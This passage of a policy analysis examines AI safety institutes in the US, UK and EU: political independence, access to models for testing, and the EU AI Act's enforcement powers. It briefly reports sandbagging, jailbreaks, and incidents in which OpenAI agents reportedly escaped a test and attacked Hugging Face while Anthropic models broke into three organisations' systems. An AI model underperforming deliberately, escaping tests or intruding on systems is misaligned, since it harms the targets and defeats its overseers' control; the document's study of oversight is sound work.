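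Poor coordination with the Commerce Department is the best argument for moving the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official told The Information that it was the reason for the plan. Decisions might have been better informed if the people who understand the tests had been present. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

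There is little sign so far of the predicted increase in funding. Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been helping to manage the centre since about April, yet its yearly allocation was still $10 million in November. Government budgets take longer than that to change, so the prediction could still come true.

Critics worry that the White House will alter or bury the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of officials changing a result, but readers who know that officials can block a report will find a favourable one harder to believe, even if it is unaltered. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued separately that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

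The move would also take three senior people out of a centre with fewer than 100 staff. If they spend their days in White House meetings, someone else will have to supervise the testers.

Britain's experience shows that an AI safety institute can work closely with political leaders and still publish criticism. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute is moving to the prime minister's office. It still publishes critical findings about American and Chinese models, and it published its November letter of warning to Andy Burnham. Burnham agreed with that letter, however, so the institute's freedom to publish has not yet been tested under a prime minister who would rather keep its findings from the public.

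### Political appointees and career managers

US presidents choose thousands of political appointees, whom they can usually dismiss, to work alongside career officials who stay when presidents change. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) asked which group runs programmes better. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace political patronage with hiring on merit.

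Lewis compared federal programmes using the White House budget office's ratings, the same ratings Lee used in the thesis on agency resources. Programmes in bureaus headed by political appointees received systematically lower grades than programmes in bureaus headed by career officials. The appointees tended to be better educated and to have more varied experience, including more management experience outside government, but none of this was associated with better grades. Career managers had spent longer in their bureaus and stayed longer in their jobs, and both were associated with better grades.

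These are associations, and a president may send appointees to the programmes that are hardest to run. The ratings also measured how well a programme documented its goals and management, which career officials may be better at. However, the result is more convincing because the ratings came from an office that worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so any favouritism should have helped them.

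Lewis's finding about time in the job is the most relevant to the US centre. Burns held the job for four days and Fall for three months, which is too short for anyone to learn how a testing programme works, fix its problems and see the results.

The finding that outside experience doesn't help probably applies less well to AI safety institutes. People can learn the work of most federal bureaus only by working there, but many of the best AI testers learned their trade at AI companies. Leung and Geoffrey Irving came to the UK institute from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both stayed for more than two years. An outsider with a secure term might therefore do better than either a career official with no knowledge of AI or an expert whom the White House can dismiss in a week.

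### Independence written into law

Laws protect some agencies from political interference, for example by giving the head a fixed term, limiting the grounds for dismissal, or forbidding ministers to overrule individual decisions. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) examined whether such rules lead to better work at competition agencies, which act against cartels and decide whether companies may merge.

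One study compared agencies' formal independence with specialists' ratings of their work. Agencies with more formal independence were rated higher. Formal accountability, such as a duty to report to parliament, had no significant effect. This may weaken the case for improving the US centre through more reporting duties, as some members of Congress hope to do, but it doesn't prove that such duties have no effect.

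Competition agencies are a fairly good comparison for AI testers because both make findings about particular companies, often large ones with friends in government, and a minister may be tempted to protect a national champion. But a competition agency's findings can block a merger, while the US centre's have no legal force. Politicians have less reason to interfere with a body that can't stop anything, and a legal guarantee of its independence would do less to protect it.

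It is also uncertain whether independence causes agencies to perform better. Countries that are good at running public agencies may be more willing to make them independent, in which case the agencies would do well even without independence. Specialists may also rate an agency more highly partly because they know it is independent.

None of the three best-known AI safety institutes has strong formal independence, because each is part of a larger body that politicians run. Britain's institute has still published freely for most of its three years, so informal freedom can be enough for a time. But that freedom does not protect an institute once the people in power change their minds, as the American centre found in June.

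### Autonomy earned through reputation

Some agencies became powerful without formal rules, so such rules can't be the whole explanation. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) examines American departments between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter uses "autonomy" to mean that officials do what they think best and politicians let them, even when the politicians would prefer something else.

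In Carpenter's account, an agency becomes independent in steps. Its officials first need aims of their own, separate from those of the politicians above them. They also need the ability to carry out those aims, which usually takes years of recruiting and keeping good people. Success then gives the agency a reputation for doing something valuable that nobody else can do. Finally, its officials build ties to many different groups, so that no single party or industry controls the agency. At that point, a politician who overrules the agency will anger many voters and organisations.

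The Department of Agriculture was one of the agencies that gained freedom from close political control. Its chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, spent more than 20 years building support for a law against adulterated food and drugs, with allies including women's clubs, doctors and state officials. Congress passed the law in 1906. The Post Office gained similar freedom and used it to expand services such as rural delivery. The Department of the Interior operated under the same Congress and constitution but never acquired the same reputation, and politicians controlled it more closely.

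Carpenter's evidence consists of detailed histories of three departments, so it can show how autonomy developed but not how often the same steps lead to it. An agency that succeeded by luck might also have gained a reputation for skill. Still, the theory accounts for differences in autonomy that legal powers would not explain, since the three departments had broadly similar formal positions.

The US centre had some of the reputation and political support that Carpenter describes. Transformer wrote that many people regard its technical staff as among the best in Washington. A Republican senator and a Democratic congressman defended the centre, and OpenAI asked the government to strengthen it. But the centre was less than three years old, and its directors didn't stay long enough to build alliances. Its supporters were mostly specialists and companies, whereas Wiley could call on the broad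 public.

Support from companies may have drawbacks as well as benefits. A developer might prefer a friendly civilian tester to security officials who could delay its next model, which would give OpenAI a reason to support the centre regardless of the quality of its work. Politicians may suspect this motive, and the public cannot easily tell whether it is the real one.

Publishing is one of the main ways a testing body can earn a wider reputation, because hospitals, banks and journalists can't value a report they have never seen. If officials keep the centre's work private for several years, it will have fewer outside defenders the next time somebody wants to restrict it. By contrast, Irving described how the UK institute gained more freedom through its results.

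### Why independence and political support can conflict

An AI safety institute needs political support to get funding, to have its advice heard, and sometimes to persuade developers to cooperate. It needs independence so that it can reach and publish conclusions its government dislikes. Both improve its work, but efforts to gain one may weaken the other.

Ministers value advice that is quick, private and useful for the decision in front of them. An institute that provides such advice will become more important to them, see more secrets and have more say in what the government does. Ministers will also have more reason to care what it says in public. A report on a model's dangers attracts little interference if nobody in power reads it, but it could embarrass a president who has just approved the model on the institute's advice.

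Suppose an institute finds 20 serious flaws in a year. While it works at a distance from the government, it publishes all 20, and ministers act on 4. After it moves into the president's office, ministers act on 10 but let it publish only 5. The move probably makes the country safer if most of the flaws need government action, such as a warning to power companies, but probably makes it less safe if most need users to protect themselves or rival developers to check their own models for the same problem. Outsiders will find it hard to judge which is true because they can see only a quarter of the findings.

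A government can reduce the conflict by making promises before it knows the results. It could set the institute's budget for several years, give the director a fixed term, and agree that the institute will publish its reports unless a named official explains in writing why a detail is dangerous. None of this would cost much. A determined government could still break these promises, but it would have to do so openly.

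Support that depends on one leader can also disappear with that leader. The US centre began as a Biden project, and the Trump administration gave it a new name and different priorities within five months. Its position may soon change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and that many have promised to investigate AI policy. From January, their committees will be able to subpoena the kind of answers that Khanna, in the minority, could only request. If the centre's senior officials are working in the White House by then, Democrats may treat them as part of the administration under investigation, even if the testers have done nothing to deserve it.

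## Access to models and legal powers

Even an institute with money, experts and its government's support needs access to a model before it can test it. Most of the leading models are kept on their developers' computers, and a developer can refuse to share one, share a restricted version, or share it too late for a proper test. The UK institute relies on developers' consent. The EU AI Office has had a legal right to examine models since August 2026, but it has far fewer specialists than the UK institute.

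### From request to report

The kind of access testers have limits what they can conclude. Most outside testers get only black-box access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). That makes it hard to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results.

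Testers also need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether it is unable to help or its safeguards are stopping it. Testing it without safeguards shows what it can do, and testing it with them shows how much of that a criminal could still get. An institute that tests only the version with safeguards might call a model safe even though a jailbreak could make it dangerous.

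Outside testers broadly agree that longer access makes an evaluation more thorough, the Future of Life Institute reports. Suppose that a team needs 40 hours on average to find a particular flaw, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance that it has found the flaw after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/40)

This is 39% after 20 hours and 86% after 80. If the developer allows only 20 hours, the institute could still reach 86% by having four teams work at once, provided they don't all try the same ideas. Money can therefore make up for short access but not for a refusal, because access time is then zero however many teams the institute has.

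Extra teams are useful only if the model can respond to them quickly enough. A test of 10,000 attempts that last five minutes each takes about eight hours if the developer lets the institute run 100 at once. If the limit is five at once, the test takes about a week, which can use up the whole testing period.

Non-disclosure agreements in Britain and, reportedly, White House officials in the US may prevent testers from publishing their results. Neither country requires developers to act on what the testers find, so OpenAI's update to GPT-5.5's safeguards was voluntary.

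### Access by agreement

In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the US centre access to major new models before and after their release. The UK institute also has voluntary arrangements, including those for its autumn tests of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

Developers have several reasons to give institutes access to their models. The UK institute finds flaws that developers have missed. Government testers can consult specialists in weapons and computer security whom a company would struggle to hire. A good result from a respected state body may also reassure customers and ministers. A skilled institute can therefore offer developers something in return for access, though it has less to offer a developer that is in a hurry or whose own testers are just as good.

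The access arrangement can fail partly, as when the UK institute could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, or completely, as when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the US in September. Anthropic's decision applied to every foreign organisation, so it was not a judgement on British testers, and the summer's American export controls may have influenced it. If so, hiring better testers would not have helped, and even a British law on access might only have left Anthropic with conflicting orders from two governments.

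An institute that depends on a developer's consent for access could also become less critical, since it will want to see the developer's next model. The UK institute did publish its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so it is sometimes critical in public. But outsiders can't count the criticisms it has made only in private.

Until this summer, the EU also relied on goodwill. In June the Commission's Henna Virkkunen pointed out that access to models would become mandatory only in August. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Anthropic had by then offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The UK institute had already tested Mythos Preview and published its findings in the spring. This is only one case, but a reputation for good testing seems to have brought the UK institute access earlier than the prospect of legal powers brought it to the EU.

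### What the AI Act allows

Four articles of the AI Act set out the EU's powers over models, covering information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101). The European Commission reproduces these articles in an online guide. "Systemic risk" in these articles roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

| Article | What the EU can do | Main limits |
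|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access as deep as source code | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board of member states. It may act only if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate. A demand to reduce a systemic risk needs serious concerns from an evaluation |
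| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

A developer that ignores a request made under the third power risks a fine, and the same maximum applies to one that withholds information or access. Article 101 sets that maximum at 3% of turnover, although Christoph put it at 1% for withholding information or access. For Alphabet, the difference is between about €3 billion and more than €9 billion. A company might be more tempted to withhold an embarrassing document if it risked only the smaller sum.

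In July, the European Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). On paper, these rules solve most of the problems that outside testers complain about. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot slow a test by limiting the number of attempts. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

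CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that the draft rules gave developers as little as 14 days to answer preliminary findings against them. The final rules give them at least 21. The Future of Life Institute asked that appointed experts declare their interests, and the final rules require this. It also asked the Commission to allow more time for complex models and to publish a summary of each evaluation, but the final rules require neither. The EU AI Office could therefore have complete access to a model and still tell the public less about it than the UK institute does.

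One gap in these powers is that developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. This gap is fairly small because the most capable models are newer.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Testers are most useful before release, when a developer can still fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but the AI Act exempts some research and development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during internal testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

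The Commission seems to expect that it will sometimes act before a model is released. Developers have to tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The July rules also let it keep a model off the market as an emergency measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. It is less clear whether the Commission can demand to test an unreleased model without such evidence, and a court may have to decide.

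### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, though published accounts differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026, while a law firm's note on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August.

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so it was well placed to know when the requests arrived. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent them (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. The law firm probably mistook the date of the announcement for the date the Commission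 sent the requests.

Sources also disagree on the number of recipients. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. But Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission's figure of more than 30 therefore probably covers both groups.

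In its safety questions, the Office asked how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor their models' use after release. It also asked what access developers give outside testers and whether they follow the testers' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Office sent the questions with guidance on how outside testing should work.

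Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, such as those inside very large online platforms. But Article 91 obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to answer.

The requests followed two events in July. OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered some documents about these incidents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews' reporting.

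On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Fines can't make a company disclose incidents it hasn't noticed, so the EU would need either better monitoring inside the companies or investigators who can find such incidents without their help.

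The new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are getting harder to monitor. It received the answers on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek (*L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

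Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources thought the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, which would be one way around the exemption. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

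### Strong powers and a small team

The EU AI Office does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model in its first four months. It may have learned a good deal in private meetings with developers, and four months is not long for a new regulator. Still, 92 days passed between its first requests and the answers to its second set. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced, but the developer cooperated and the institute had no legal procedure to follow. The Commission, by contrast, has to build a case that could survive in court.

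But the Office's requests reached companies that the UK institute can't compel, including some in China. Sending 30 letters takes hardly more staff than sending three, so a small team can question a whole industry. Testing needs far more staff. If each evaluation takes five people a year, as in the invented institute, testing one model from each of the 10 or so companies that received safety questions would take about 50 people, more than the Office's entire safety unit.

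This probably explains why the Office asked so much about outside testers. Virkkunen said that the Act obliges developers to have outside experts test their very capable models. If the Office can make developers pay for good independent tests, it doesn't need to run them all. However, testers who depend on a developer for access and future work have a reason to please it, so someone in Brussels has to be able to recognise a weak report. Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued similarly in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, that the most demanding duties in the Act rely on what developers declare about themselves and that the EU should build the capacity to check.

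The Office can also appoint its own outside experts, either directly from its scientific panel or from a standing list, so a bigger budget would buy some of the expertise it lacks. But few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for the developers. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute suggested ignoring such past ties until August 2028. Under the final rules, the Commission must consider an expert's links with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but these links don't automatically exclude anyone.

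Even if an institute hires outside experts and has the legal power to obtain documents and models, it needs staff who know what to look for. A decision that demands access has to specify the tools, components and conditions the developer must provide. An official who doesn't know that testers need a version without safeguards might not ask for one, and the developer could then comply with the decision while the testers missed the main danger.

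Expertise is a better substitute for legal power, at least for some models. An institute doesn't need permission to test a model with downloadable weights, and many developers of closed models will cooperate with testers who help them. If a developer refuses to share a model before its release, the institute can often still learn something by testing the public version as an ordinary customer, though too late to prevent early harm and only with safeguards in place. This fails when a developer restricts a powerful model to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and such models may be the ones a government most needs to understand.

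Developers sometimes let the UK institute test fewer models than its staff could handle, while the EU AI Office has a legal right to test more models than its staff could manage. The EU office would therefore benefit more from money for extra testers, if the Commission could hire them, and the UK institute would benefit more from a legal right of access. Such a right would cost the British government little, but its effect is hard to predict because developers could respond by releasing their models in Britain later, or not at all. They would lose more by staying out of the EU, which is a much larger market.

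Legal powers might also spoil the voluntary cooperation that British testers depend on. A developer that fears a fine has a reason to send lawyers to meetings where it used to send engineers. The EU is trying to avoid this. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office described technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety questions in August because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Developers therefore have a good reason to talk informally, since they may avoid a formal request. OpenAI and Anthropic will have less reason to be open if the Commission starts proceedings against them, because anything they reveal could help justify a fine.
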